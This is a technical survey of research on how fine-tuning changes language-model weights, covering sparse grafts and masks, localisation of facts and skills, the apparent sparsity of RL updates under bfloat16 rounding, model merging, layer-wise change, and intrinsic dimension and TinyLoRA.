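Selecting which weights to keep is powerful when the mask is large. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019), the weights stayed frozen at their random starting values, and training adjusted only a mask that switched weights off. The masked networks reached 95.3% accuracy on handwritten digits and 65.4% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) matched a normally trained network with a mask over random weights. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Masking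 as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models*, applied masks to pretrained models, including RoBERTa. On eleven language tasks, choosing which pretrained weights to keep worked about as well as fine-tuning them.

These masks can switch each weight on or off separately, so they can store up to one bit per weight. For a model of RoBERTa's size, that is tens of millions of bits, hundreds of times as many as a sparse graft can store. The results show that a mask can encode a skill, but they don't establish that a mask of 8,500 weights does.

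Running a mask search on a randomised network can show how much the search itself contributes to the score. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, tested this with BERT, a language model similar to RoBERTa. They trained masks over whole neurons, together with a small output layer, and repeated the search after resetting BERT's internal layers to random values. On dependency parsing, the task of identifying grammatical links between words, the score fell from 86.9% to 54.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same randomised model reached 79.1%, so the mask search was much less able to learn the task than fine-tuning was. On labelling parts of speech, the masked random model still scored 87.5%, against 93.4% for the pretrained one. Much of that task depends only on knowing the word, and the word embeddings kept their pretrained values.

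The surviving weights also clustered in particular layers in the pretrained model, but spread evenly in the randomised control. This clustering is harder to explain as a product of the search alone. *Break It Down* (2023) describes the same kind of control for masks that pick out parts of a network, for the same reason.

The matching control for grafting would shuffle the entries of the update Δ within each matrix, keeping their sizes and signs but not their arrangement. If the mask search still found a sparse region with high accuracy, the result would be due to the search. If it failed, the original arrangement must have mattered. There seems to be no published test of this kind for grafting. Panigrahi and colleagues tried random regions, but that comparison removes the search as well as the location, so it cannot separate their effects.

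*On Lottery Tickets and Minimal Task Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) includes a related shuffling experiment on networks trained to imitate an expert at control tasks. Shuffling the starting weights under a pruning mask usually did little harm, but shuffling the mask as well did a lot. The networks were trained after the shuffle, though, so training could have repaired the damage.

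In a large language model, a shuffled update might do surprisingly well. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that trying a reasonable number of random changes to a large pretrained model's weights will turn up some that substantially improve it on a given task. Untrained networks have hardly any such improvements near their initial weights. If good solutions are that common around the pretrained weights, a search can find one without help from fine-tuning, so the shuffled-update control becomes more important as models grow.

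### Training the same region again

Panigrahi and colleagues did run a different test, which separates the positions of a region's weights from their values. They reset the region to its pretrained values and retrained it with every other weight frozen. They also compared this with BitFit, which trains only a network's biases, the constants that each layer adds to its output. Biases make up about 0.1% of the weights, ten times as many as the region contains. The table gives accuracy after training on QNLI with 4,096 examples per class. The MNLI and SNLI tests use two-label versions of those datasets.

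| Tested on | Full fine-tuning | Graft | Same region, retrained | Biases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 88.0% | 84.7% | 87.4% | 87.8% |
| MNLI | 65.7% | 71.8% | 67.0% | 60.5% |
| SNLI | 62.1% | 80.1% | 66.4% | 57.4% |

On QNLI, retraining recovered most of the accuracy that the graft had lost. It also kept most of the improvement in calibration, with a calibration error of 2.0, compared with 1.0 for the graft and 10.2 for full fine-tuning. But transfer to SNLI fell by almost 14 points, to only a little above full fine-tuning. The exact size of this drop is uncertain because the retrained SNLI scores had a spread of about seven points between draws of the data. After training on film reviews, where the graft had little advantage on new data, retraining made almost no difference.

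The positions alone therefore don't explain why the graft performs better on unfamiliar data. The values matter too, and they came from a run in which all the other weights were also trained. When only the region is trained, its weights can move further towards whatever fits QNLI. This is a plausible explanation for the drop, though the experiment doesn't test it directly.

Being able to train a skill into a set of weights doesn't mean that ordinary fine-tuning puts it there. Training only the biases gave 87.8% on QNLI, but when Panigrahi and colleagues copied only the biases from a fully fine-tuned model, the graft did badly.

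### Training randomly chosen weights

If biases can hold a skill, perhaps almost any weights can. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, tested this by choosing weights at random before fine-tuning and training only those. They used three sizes of the language model OPT and chose the weights only from the query and value matrices of the attention layers. Each of the eleven tasks had 1,000 training examples. The table gives average scores, with the best learning rate for each method.

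| Weights trained | OPT, 125 million | OPT, 1.3 billion | OPT, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62.4 | 70.2 | 75.8 |
| LoRA | 62.0 | 70.8 | 75.9 |
| Random 0.1% | 62.1 | 70.9 | 75.8 |
| Random 0.01% | 60.6 | 70.3 | 76.1 |
| Random 0.001% | 57.0 | 66.7 | 75.2 |

The smallest share, 0.001%, is about 1,250 weights in the smallest model and 130,000 in the largest. In the smallest model, a random 0.01% is about 12,500 weights, close to the size of a RoBERTa graft, and training only those lowered the average score by less than two points. But when Panigrahi and colleagues grafted a random 0.01% of an existing QNLI update, accuracy was 50.7%, no better than guessing. A model can therefore learn a skill by training a random set of weights, even though grafting a random part of a finished update doesn't transfer the skill.

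The averages make the smallest sets of weights look somewhat better than they are. On one task, WSC, seven of the fifteen results are exactly 63.5%, which suggests that many of the models simply gave the more common answer. SQuAD, where the model answers questions about a passage, is more informative. The smallest OPT scored 62.4 with full fine-tuning, 55.7 with a random 0.01% of the weights and 41.9 with 0.001%. The largest scored 87.3, 87.6 and 86.0 respectively, so training a random 130,000 of its weights nearly matched full fine-tuning.

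Earlier researchers had treated random masking as a weak baseline. Xu and Zhang attribute its weak results to learning rates that were too low. When only 0.001% of the weights were trained, the best learning rate could be as high as 0.1, which would make ordinary fine-tuning diverge. On a film-review task with Llama 2, the best rate was 0.000001 for full fine-tuning and 0.05 for the sparsest random mask, 50,000 times higher.

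Xu and Zhang's analysis of linear regression, a simpler case, shows why such large steps can be safe. Let X be the matrix of n training inputs and M the mask. Gradient descent on the masked weights converges only if the learning rate is below 2n/λ₁, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of MXᵀXM and measures how steeply the loss can curve. When a random share p of the weights is trainable, λ₁ shrinks to roughly p times its full value, so the largest safe rate grows roughly as 1/p. In the language models, they also found that sparser masks gave a flatter loss and that the weights ended up further from their starting point, even though fewer of them could move. Random masking reaches solutions that ordinary fine-tuning would miss because it settles on nearer ones.

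The choice of weights still makes some difference. Masks made of whole matrix columns did worse than scattered ones and lost accuracy faster as they shrank. Small sets also fell short when there was more training data. On MultiRC, a reading task with about 27,000 training examples, the 1.3-billion-weight model scored 81.2% with full fine-tuning and 74.5% when only a random 0.01% of the weights were trained. *SliceFine* (2025) reports competitive results from random masks on other models, but it trains 10% of the weights in RoBERTa and 1% in larger language models. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) varies which entries of a LoRA update can train, but not how many. Most choices learn well when the gradients are clean, but when they are noisy, the updates to many sets largely cancel out over time, and success depends on picking weights with a consistently strong signal.

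Random masking is evidence against one reading of skill localisation, that a task belongs in a particular place in the network. It doesn't settle whether a given fine-tuning run put the skill in one place, because testing each random mask requires a new run.

Panigrahi and colleagues compared the learned region with FISH masks, which select the weights to which the pretrained model's predictions are most sensitive. On the SST-2 film reviews, grafting the 0.01% of weights in a FISH mask gave 90.8% accuracy, compared with 92.4% for the learned region and 77.8% for a random one. Of the weights in either the FISH mask or the learned region, only 9% were in both. Two mostly different sets of weights from the same update could therefore produce most of the skill, although the shared weights may have contributed disproportionately. The result depends on the task, since a FISH graft of the same size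 reached only 65.1% on QNLI.

### Other sets that work

Studies of language model behaviour have had the same problem with uniqueness. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) re-examined a finding that truthfulness is located in 16 of the 1,024 attention heads of Alpaca, a chat model with seven billion weights. The original method selected the heads whose outputs best distinguished true answers from false ones, then steered the model by adding a fixed vector to each head's output. Steering the selected heads this way worked far better than steering random ones.

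Wang and Veitch then replaced the fixed vectors with the best edits they could train to the same heads. These edits made the model about as truthful and informative as training the output matrices of all the attention layers did. But trained edits to 16 random heads often worked just as well. They also tried editing single heads, and 5 of the 24 they picked at random worked just as well, though none of the five was good at distinguishing true answers from false ones. The selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions. The result covers one behaviour in one model, but it shows that even when a very small edit has a very large effect, that is weak evidence that its location is special.

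Showing that a set of weights is necessary doesn't guarantee that it is unique either. *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* (2023) describes a search for sets of weights whose removal makes a model lose chosen facts. Searches with different random seeds found largely different sets. Removing only the weights that the sets had in common did not make the model worse at predicting the facts, so there was no small shared core that held the knowledge.

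### Where facts appear and where edits work

Finding where a model computes something needs a different kind of test, such as causal tracing. The researcher gives the model a prompt such as "Paris is located in" and adds noise to the representation of "Paris" so that the right answer becomes unlikely. The researcher then restores the internal state from a run without noise, at one token and a few neighbouring layers. If the right answer becomes likely again, the restored state carried information about it.

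Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether tracing also shows where to change a fact. They took 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights. For each fact, they used an editing method called ROME to make the model give a false answer. ROME makes a rank-one change to a matrix in one feed-forward layer. They measured success by how much the edit raised the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise.

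Tracing results barely helped predict whether an edit would succeed. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13). At most other layers, it was close to zero. Choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Tracing explained little of the variation in editing success partly because ROME works so well. Its average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so results varied little between facts. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning of one or five layers, and other goals, such as erasing or reinforcing a fact. Tracing never explained more than about an additional 3% of the variation. It helped most when the editing task used the same noisy prompts as the tracing,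 which made the two tasks as similar as possible.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to do so. An edit at one layer can then override information that the model adds at others. They conclude that tracing and editing address different questions, not that tracing is wrong. Their evidence comes from short factual prompts and two models of modest size, and it concerns facts from pretraining, not skills from fine-tuning. The distinction still applies directly to grafting. A graft, like an edit, shows where changing the weights produces the right behaviour, but the model may do most of the computation for that behaviour elsewhere.

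The neurons located for a fact can also depend on how the query is worded. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, located the neurons behind individual facts using several wordings of the same query. For 77% of the facts in an eight-billion-weight Llama 3 model, three different methods each found largely different neurons for different wordings. Erasing the neurons found for one wording of such a fact had almost no effect on the model's answers to the other wordings. Erasing the neurons for all the wordings affected those answers much more, but it also roughly doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text.

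### Copying weights and copying activations

Sun and colleagues applied both kinds of test to the same fine-tuned behaviour. Besides copying the weights of neurons and attention heads from instruction-tuned Llama models into their base models, they copied activations, the numbers that a component outputs while the model runs. For each component c, they measured the share of the gap between the two models that the copy closed:

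E(c) = average of [F(base with c copied) − F(base)] / [F(tuned) − F(base)]

Here F measures how closely the model's internal state, at a chosen layer, points in the direction associated with obeying the instruction.

Copying a component's weights tests whether fine-tuning changed that component in a way that helps. Copying its activations also carries over the effects of changes to earlier components. A head that collects a signal from them can therefore look important in the second test even if its own weights barely matter.

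The tests picked out different components. For the instruction to write in capital letters, copying activations identified mostly attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights identified mostly neurons in the early layers. Sun and colleagues then looked for the earlier neurons that supplied the most important heads. In the smallest model, the neurons supplying the best-matching head had an overlap of 0.78, on a scale from 0 to 1, with those found by copying weights. The average over the top 20 heads was 0.51, and it was lower for most other instructions. The important heads also attended more to the words of the instruction than the same heads in the base model did. These results fit a process in which early neurons recognise the instruction and middle heads gather and pass on the result.

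They also tested whether components were necessary by disabling them in the instruction-tuned model. Performance collapsed suddenly when a fairly small group of early neurons was disabled, although no single neuron accounted for the collapse. Scoring each neuron separately can miss this kind of dependence, and so can a graft that tests only whether a set is sufficient.

The evidence that attention heads are not a source of the behaviour is less complete than the evidence that neurons are. Sun and colleagues copied all of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, but only an attention head's query and output weights, because several heads in some of these models share key and value weights. The test would therefore not have detected changes that fine-tuning made to those shared weights.

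## How many weights fine-tuning changes

Grafting selects a few thousand weights from a finished update, but it doesn't measure how many weights training changed. Supervised fine-tuning usually changes almost all of them. RL appears to leave most of them unchanged, and researchers disagree about why. Much of the disagreement is about the precision with which computers store the weights.

### Counting changed weights

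Mukherjee and colleagues found that 68.5% to 96.0% of weights were unchanged after RL, compared with only 6% to 15% after SFT. They counted a weight as unchanged if its values before and after training differed by at most 0.00001. All their models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. The unchanged share was also high in long RL runs. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained with about 8,000 steps of RL and no SFT, 86% of weights were unchanged. In a run with PRIME, an RL method that also rewards intermediate steps of reasoning, the share fell slowly and then levelled off at around 80%.

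Nearly every matrix in every layer had a similar share of changed weights. The exception was LayerNorm, whose weights hardly changed, although sparse grafts include many of them.

Mukherjee and colleagues retrained the changed weights rather than copying them into the original model, which would prove little because those weights make up the whole measured update. Starting from the original model, they repeated the training with the same data and settings, but set the gradient to zero for every weight outside the changed set, which they call a subnetwork. The retrained models did slightly better than the fully trained ones, with 41.9% against 40.3% on average over five tests for DPO, and 72.2% against 69.8% on mathematics problems for PRIME. These scores don't show that the subnetwork is special, since Xu and Zhang matched full fine-tuning with much smaller random sets of weights.

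Mukherjee and colleagues also conclude that retraining only the subnetwork produces nearly the same weights as the original run. Within the tolerance of 0.00001, 94.0% of the weights agreed for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. But the weights outside the subnetwork agree automatically, because neither run moved them by more than the tolerance. Those weights made up about 80% of the PRIME model, so only a little over half of the retrained weights can have matched. All the weights agreed within a tolerance of 0.0001, but this is a weak test because RL moves most weights so little.

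Separate fine-tuning runs change the same weights more often than chance would predict. Two DPO runs that differed only in their random seed each changed 36.7% of the weights. About 60% of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with the 36.7% expected if the positions were independent. When the seed, the data and the algorithm all differed, the weights changed in both runs made up 59.1% of those changed in one run and 33.2% of those changed in the other, compared with 23.0% and 12.9% expected by chance.

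The contrast between RL and SFT depends partly on where the training answers come from. Removing the penalty for drifting from the reference model made almost no difference, with 68.8% of weights unchanged instead of 69.8%. The source of the answers made a large one:

| Model and training | Training answers | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SFT | The model's own, filtered for quality | 91.2% |
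| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SFT in repeated rounds | The model's own, filtered for quality | 69.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | Unlike the model's own | 6.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO after SFT | Similar to the model's own | 81.4% |
| Zephyr-7B, DPO | Unlike the model's own | 7.7% |

SFT can therefore produce a sparse update, and DPO can produce a dense one. However, several of these are public models from different developers, so their learning rates and training lengths probably differ too.

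### How rounding hides small steps

A bfloat16 number uses one bit for its sign, eight for its exponent and seven for its fraction. The seven fraction bits give 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next, so the gaps are wider for larger numbers. The gaps are 0.0078 between 1 and 2, and 0.0625 between 8 and 16. When a program adds a small change to a stored weight, it rounds the result to the nearest available value. If the change is less than half the gap, the weight stays the same. Singh (2026) explains in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* that rounding always erases a change smaller than 1/512 of the weight, and for some weights it erases changes of up to 1/256.

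Typical steps in RL are well below that limit. For each weight, the Adam family of optimisers, which includes AdamW, takes a step of

η · m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the gradient stays steady, m and √v are about equal and the step is about η, however large or small the gradient is. If the gradient keeps changing sign, m shrinks and so does the step.

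By the 1/256 rule of thumb, a weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 before its stored value changes, which takes 26 steps in the same direction at a learning rate of 0.000003. The exact figure is a little lower, because bfloat16 values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart and a weight that starts exactly on one of them has to move only half that distance, 0.00006, which takes 20 steps.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured the effect by training five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on mathematics problems, for 400 steps each at this learning rate. At each step, about 99% of the gradients were non-zero, but about 99% of the weights kept exactly the same bfloat16 value. The share of unchanged weights stayed above 98% at every step.

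The sizes of the weights explain most of this. A step of 0.000003 is likely to change only weights smaller than about 0.0008, and between 94.8% and 97.6% of the weights in these models are larger than that. As expected, the number of weights that changed at each step also grew as the learning rate rose from zero over the first 20 steps.

Rounding may also explain why LayerNorm weights hardly change in RL. These weights usually start at 1, and one that is still close to 1 would need at least 650 steps of 0.000003 in the same direction before its bfloat16 value changed. The useful LayerNorm changes found in grafting experiments on RoBERTa don't contradict this, because those experiments used SFT at much higher learning rates.

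### Hidden and lost changes

Changes too small to register can add up or be lost, depending on how the training program stores the weights. Many programs keep a master copy in float32, a 32-bit format with much finer spacing, and round it to bfloat16 only for the model's calculations. Small steps then add up in the master copy until the rounded value changes. In a run of this kind, Miahi and Belilovsky still found more than 99.4% of the rounded weights unchanged at each step. Without a master copy, the program discards any step that is too small, and the next step starts from the same value.

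Singh studied the second case in robot-control models trained by SFT on demonstrations. Without a master copy, rounding erased at least 79% of the updates to bfloat16 weights at every step checked. Keeping the weights in float32 raised one model's success rate from 89.0% to 97.7% at the usual learning rate, and from 5.1% to 80.9% at a tenth of it, though the models trained at the lower rate had not finished learning. Singh also examined 40 public versions of another robot model that had probably lost updates in the same way. In the median version, 22% of the weights checked were identical to the original model's, so rounding can leave weights unchanged in SFT as well.

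The figures for a single step can't be compared directly with those for a whole run. Miahi and Belilovsky found that fewer than 3% of weights had changed after 32 steps. If each step had changed a new random 0.5% to 1% of weights, 15% to 28% would have changed. Many of the changes must therefore come from the same weights moving back and forth, probably because they are close to a rounding boundary.

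Over a whole run, the direction of the steps matters as much as their size. In 400 steps of 0.000003, a weight of 0.02 that always moved the same way would travel 0.0012, or about ten gaps between bfloat16 values. If each step went up or down at random, the weight would typically end up only 0.00006 from where it started, just enough to change its stored value. This calculation is rough because successive Adam steps are not independent, but it shows that when a float32 master copy is in use, a weight that looks unchanged after hundreds of steps has usually received steps that largely cancelled out. This could also be why the source of the training answers matters, since a model that already gives similar answers may receive gradients with less consistent directions.

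Training entirely in float32 is the most direct test of whether RL leaves most weights unchanged. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated their training in float32 and got identical performance with no sparsity. They also found that both RL and SFT produced full-rank updates. Their result fits the dense gradients that Miahi and Belilovsky measured, and it rules out the idea that RL must leave most weights exactly unchanged. It also weakens a suggestion by Mukherjee and colleagues that RL preserves old abilities better than SFT because it changes fewer weights.

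### A disputed preference for certain weights

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (*The Path Not Taken*, 2025) agree that the sparsity is superficial, but they argue that rounding reveals a real tendency for RL to change some weights rather than others. They also object that the fixed tolerance of 0.00001 misses some real changes, because bfloat16 values below about 0.002 can be closer together than that. They instead counted a weight as unchanged only if its stored value was exactly the same. By this measure, RL left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged in a newer set of models, and SFT left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged.

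Two of the RL models that Zhu and colleagues measured, DeepScaleR and DeepCoder, also appear in *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which uses the fixed tolerance. Wu and colleagues report that 77% of weights were unchanged in DeepScaleR and 70% in DeepCoder, whereas Zhu and colleagues report 54% and 46%. The tolerance probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because only about 6% of the weights in a similar model are below 0.002. The two groups may also have processed the files differently. Because their results for the same models differ by more than 20 percentage points, small differences between studies are weak evidence about the training methods.

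Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern in three stages, which they call gates. The first is that RL learns from the model's own answers, so each step changes the probabilities of those answers only slightly. Suppose that one step changes them by at most K, measured as a KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If Δ is the change in the weights over that step, its length is at most about

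√(2K/μ)

where μ is the smallest curvature in the directions the step can take. Curvature here means how sharply the model's outputs respond to a move in the weights. For the same effect on the outputs, weights can move further in directions of low curvature.

The second gate is the structure of the pretrained model. A weight matrix can be written as a sum of column-times-row products. Zhu and colleagues call the strongest of these the principal directions and argue that RL avoids them because curvature there is high. The third gate is rounding, which hides the small changes that RL makes to the weights it avoids. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) adopts the same explanation for its RL runs. About 99% of bfloat16 weights in those runs stayed the same at each step, although the float32 update could be nearly dense.

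The inequality in the first gate limits the size of a step but not its direction, so the claim about principal directions depends on experiments. Zhu and colleagues made a low-rank approximation of each weight matrix and called its largest entries principal weights. RL changed fewer of these than chance would predict, and more of the weights that started small. But rounding alone would produce a similar pattern, because small weights change their stored values most easily and principal weights are likely to be large in the original matrix too. Comparing principal weights with other weights of the same size, or comparing float32 updates, would better separate the two explanations.

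Another test has the same weakness. Zhu and colleagues rotated the value and output matrices in two attention layers of Qwen3-4B so that the rotations cancelled, leaving the model's behaviour unchanged. They also reordered the attention heads in one of these layers. After RL, the changed positions in the two layers overlapped with those from an ordinary run only at chance level, while the overlap in untouched layers stayed high. They take this as causal evidence that the pretrained structure steers the updates. But a rotation also changes which entries are small, and reordering the heads moves their weights to new positions, so one would expect rounding to produce the same loss of overlap.

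Training experiments give the theory better support. When Zhu and colleagues let RL change only the principal half of the weights, the model learned more slowly than with any other subset they tried. Training only the small or non-principal weights, about 70% of the total, closely matched the course of full training. PiSSA, a form of LoRA that starts from the principal directions, did no better than ordinary LoRA in RL, and its training often collapsed sooner at higher learning rates. This result is harder to attribute to rounding, because low-rank training doesn't depend in the same way on which individual weight updates survive it.

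SFT also rotated the principal directions much more than RL did, even in a pair of models with similar mathematics scores. A smaller update of any kind would tend to rotate them less, so this difference does not necessarily show that RL avoids the principal directions.

### Shared positions without shared directions

Zhu and colleagues compared five RL models trained from the same 1.5-billion-weight model on different data. In the layer they examined most closely, of the positions changed in at least one of two models, an average of 55% to 60% were changed in both, depending on the matrix, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. The changes formed stripes along particular rows or columns. However, Wu and colleagues found that the updates of separately trained RL models were nearly orthogonal in almost every layer.

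Both findings can be true because the cosine depends on the signs and sizes of the changes as well as their positions. Suppose fine-tuning raises two weights by 1 in one model, while in another it raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1. The same weights have changed in both models, but the products of their changes are 1 and −1, which add up to zero, so the cosine is zero.

Something similar happened with two of the seven-billion-weight models that Wu and colleagues compared, both trained in mathematics by RL. Training changed 14.3% of the weights in one model and 23.3% in the other. If the positions were independent, 3.3% of the weights would have changed in both, but 11.5% did, about three and a half times as many. For about half of these weights (5.6% of the total), the changes were in opposite directions. The starting model therefore seems to influence which weights change visibly,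 perhaps just because some are smaller than others, while the direction varies from run to run.

Wu and colleagues found that averaging the weights of RL models worked badly. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, the two RL models scored 72.5% and 80.1%, but their average scored 63.0%, below the 71.5% of the model they started from. An average of two SFT models scored 71.9%, compared with 71.5% and 45.5% for the originals. Wu and colleagues count this as a gain of 13 points over the mean of the two scores, but it is only 0.4 points above the better model. On easier school problems, the SFT average scored 94.2%, well above the 86.8% and 86.2% of the original models. With smaller models, the SFT average also scored below the mean of its two original models on MATH, though by less than the RL average did.

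Orthogonal updates alone can't explain these failures. If a model's outputs responded linearly to changes in its weights, orthogonal updates would interfere less than opposing ones. Another pair, DeepScaleR for mathematics and DeepCoder for programming, doesn't fit this explanation either. Both models changed 18.5% of the weights, and they moved only about a tenth of these in opposite directions. Yet the averaged model scored 15.2% on a programming test, compared with 36.6% for DeepCoder and 32.9% for DeepScaleR. Wu and colleagues suggest that RL creates fragile internal pathways that averaging disrupts. Their main evidence is a two-dimensional picture of a few models' activations.

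The paper also proposes a merging method that uses gradients to choose between the two changes to a weight when their signs conflict. For the pair of larger mathematics models, this method raised the MATH score to 70.8%, still just below the starting model's score.

### Changes by layer

Wu and colleagues report that RL makes most of its changes in the "intermediate layers", by which they mean all the layers between input and output, as opposed to the token embeddings, the output head that scores possible next tokens, and the normalisation weights. Within those layers, the amount of change was fairly steady with depth, as Mukherjee and colleagues also found. SFT showed a similar pattern but also changed the output head substantially.

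The size of the changes in SFT varies with depth. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) measured the change in each layer's attention matrices as the square root of the sum of squared weight changes. In a 13-billion-weight Olmo 2 model, this rose from about 0.05 in the early layers to more than 0.10 in the last.

The layers that change most are not necessarily the most useful ones to train. Zhao and colleagues divided several Olmo 2 models into five blocks of layers and trained LoRA updates in only some of them. On school mathematics problems, the seven-billion-weight model scored 37.5% when they trained only one of the three middle blocks, compared with 28% when they trained every layer. Training only the last block of the one-billion-weight model gave 13.5%, below the 19% from training all its layers. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments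 Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape LLM Alignment Quality* (2025) found a similar mismatch across many models trained with supervised fine-tuning. Weights changed most in the upper layers, but the amount of change in layers around the middle correlated most strongly with improvement in accuracy. That correlation doesn't show that changes in the middle layers caused the improvement.

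Zhao and colleagues also swapped blocks of layers between base and SFT models, but the effects were too small to be conclusive. On the general knowledge test MMLU, replacing the first or last fifth of the 13-billion-weight model's layers lowered its score by 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.3.

The most extensive study of change by depth is *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026), which covers 240 training runs on 15 models with up to 6.9 billion weights. Billa measured changes in the models' internal representations rather than in their weights, comparing each model's activations at seven depths on the same 290 texts before and after training. The comparison ignored differences that a rotation could remove. In 189 of 190 ordinary runs, change increased towards the output. Some of these runs froze the lower half of the network or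 gave early layers lower learning rates, which favoured this result, but it also appeared in every run with a uniform learning rate. The final layer's share of the change depended strongly on the model, at 42% in BERT-base and 99% in GPT-2.

Later layers might change more because training moves their weights further. To test this, Billa rescaled the updates after every step so that each layer's weights changed by 0.1% of their overall size. Change still increased with depth in 10 of 12 cases in small models where each attention block feeds into the next feed-forward block, but in only 2 of 8 cases in small models where the two blocks work side by side on the same input. With ordinary next-token training, models of both designs with 1.3 to 1.4 billion weights still showed the increase. Larger weight changes near the output therefore explain the pattern in some models but not in others. Where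 the pattern remains under this control, part of the cause may be that each layer works on the output of earlier layers, so small changes early in the network can build up.

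## How little information fine-tuning needs to add

A fine-tuning update can change billions of weights and still be described with very little information. Suppose a random number generator produces a fixed list with one entry per weight, and training sets only one number, the multiple of this list to add to the weights. Every weight changes, but anyone with the pretrained model and the generator's seed can rebuild the new model from that number. Researchers have used schemes like this to find out how little information a new skill needs, and some treat the very small amounts they found as evidence that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially.

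### Training along random directions

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained language models along a small number of random directions. They wrote the fine-tuned weights as

θ = θ₀ + Pz

where θ₀ is the list of D pretrained weights, z is a list of d trainable numbers, and P is a fixed random matrix with D rows and d columns. Each number in z sets how far the model moves along one random direction, and each direction involves practically every weight. Training starts with z at zero, which gives the pretrained model. For RoBERTa-large and 1,000 directions, P would have filled 1.42 terabytes, so they used a structured random transform that a computer can apply without storing the matrix.

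The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest d that gives a satisfactory result. Aghajanyan and colleagues called a result satisfactory if it reached 90% of the score from ordinary fine-tuning. The table gives their estimates for two paraphrase tasks, made with a version of the method in which some of the d numbers rescale whole layers.

| Model | MRPC (3,700 examples) | QQP (363,000 examples) |
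|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-large | 207 | 774 |

A model with only three weights shows how so few random directions can be enough. If the settings that solve the task fill a plane, a random line through the pretrained weights will almost always cross it, so training one number is enough. If those settings form only a line, a random line will almost always miss it but a random plane will almost always cross it, so training needs two numbers. If this picture carries over to RoBERTa-large, which has 355 million weights, the settings that solve MRPC have only about 200 fewer dimensions than the whole space.

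Pretraining seems to make good settings this common. Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained RoBERTa-base from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 steps. The dimension fell throughout the run, although pretraining never used the tasks' data. Across many public models, larger ones also tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions.

The 90% threshold makes the figures look somewhat better than they are. If full fine-tuning scores 85%, the threshold is 76.5%. On a task with two equally common answers, where guessing scores 50%, a model at that threshold has only 76% of full fine-tuning's gain over guessing.

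Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret d as the length of a description. At four bytes each, 207 numbers take 828 bytes, which is enough to specify a paraphrase classifier to anyone who already has RoBERTa-large and the random seed. They also point out that nobody had shown that ordinary fine-tuning stays within so few directions, so it may add more than the minimum their figures measure.

### Thirteen trained numbers

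Even the smallest ordinary LoRA update trains about three million numbers on an eight-billion-weight Llama model. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced TinyLoRA, which can train as few as one. It replaces a weight matrix W with

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

Only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ are trainable. U, Σ and V come from the singular value decomposition of W, which breaks W into a sum of column-times-row products, each with a strength. TinyLoRA keeps the two strongest products, with their columns in U, their rows in V and their strengths in Σ. Each Pᵢ is a fixed random 2×2 matrix. When an input reaches the layer, Vᵀ measures how much of each row pattern it contains, the matrix in brackets mixes the two measurements, and UΣ converts the result into a change in the layer's output. Keeping more than two products made the results worse,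 perhaps because the few trainable numbers became harder to optimise.

Different matrices can share the same trainable numbers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the main model in these experiments, has 196 adapted matrices, seven in each of its 28 layers, so with 13 trainable numbers, about 15 matrices share each one. If each matrix uses only one number, as the sizes of the runs suggest, training changes it by a fixed matrix multiplied by that number. Training then sets only how far, and in which direction, each group of matrices moves along a fixed line.

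The fixed changes have hardly any zero entries, so the 13 trained numbers alter nearly all of the roughly 6.5 billion weights outside the embeddings, except where rounding hides the change. The update is very large when measured by the number of weights changed, but the trained numbers take up only 26 bytes in 16-bit precision.

Morris and colleagues trained the model on the 7,500 school mathematics problems in GSM8K's training set. In the RL runs, the model answered each problem four times in each of three passes, giving about 90,000 answers, and earned a reward when its final answer exactly matched the correct one. For each update size, they kept the best of seven learning rates. RL raised the score on the test problems from a reported baseline of 76% to 91% with 13 numbers and 95% with 120. SFT reached only 83% and 84% at the same two sizes, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger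 to match RL.

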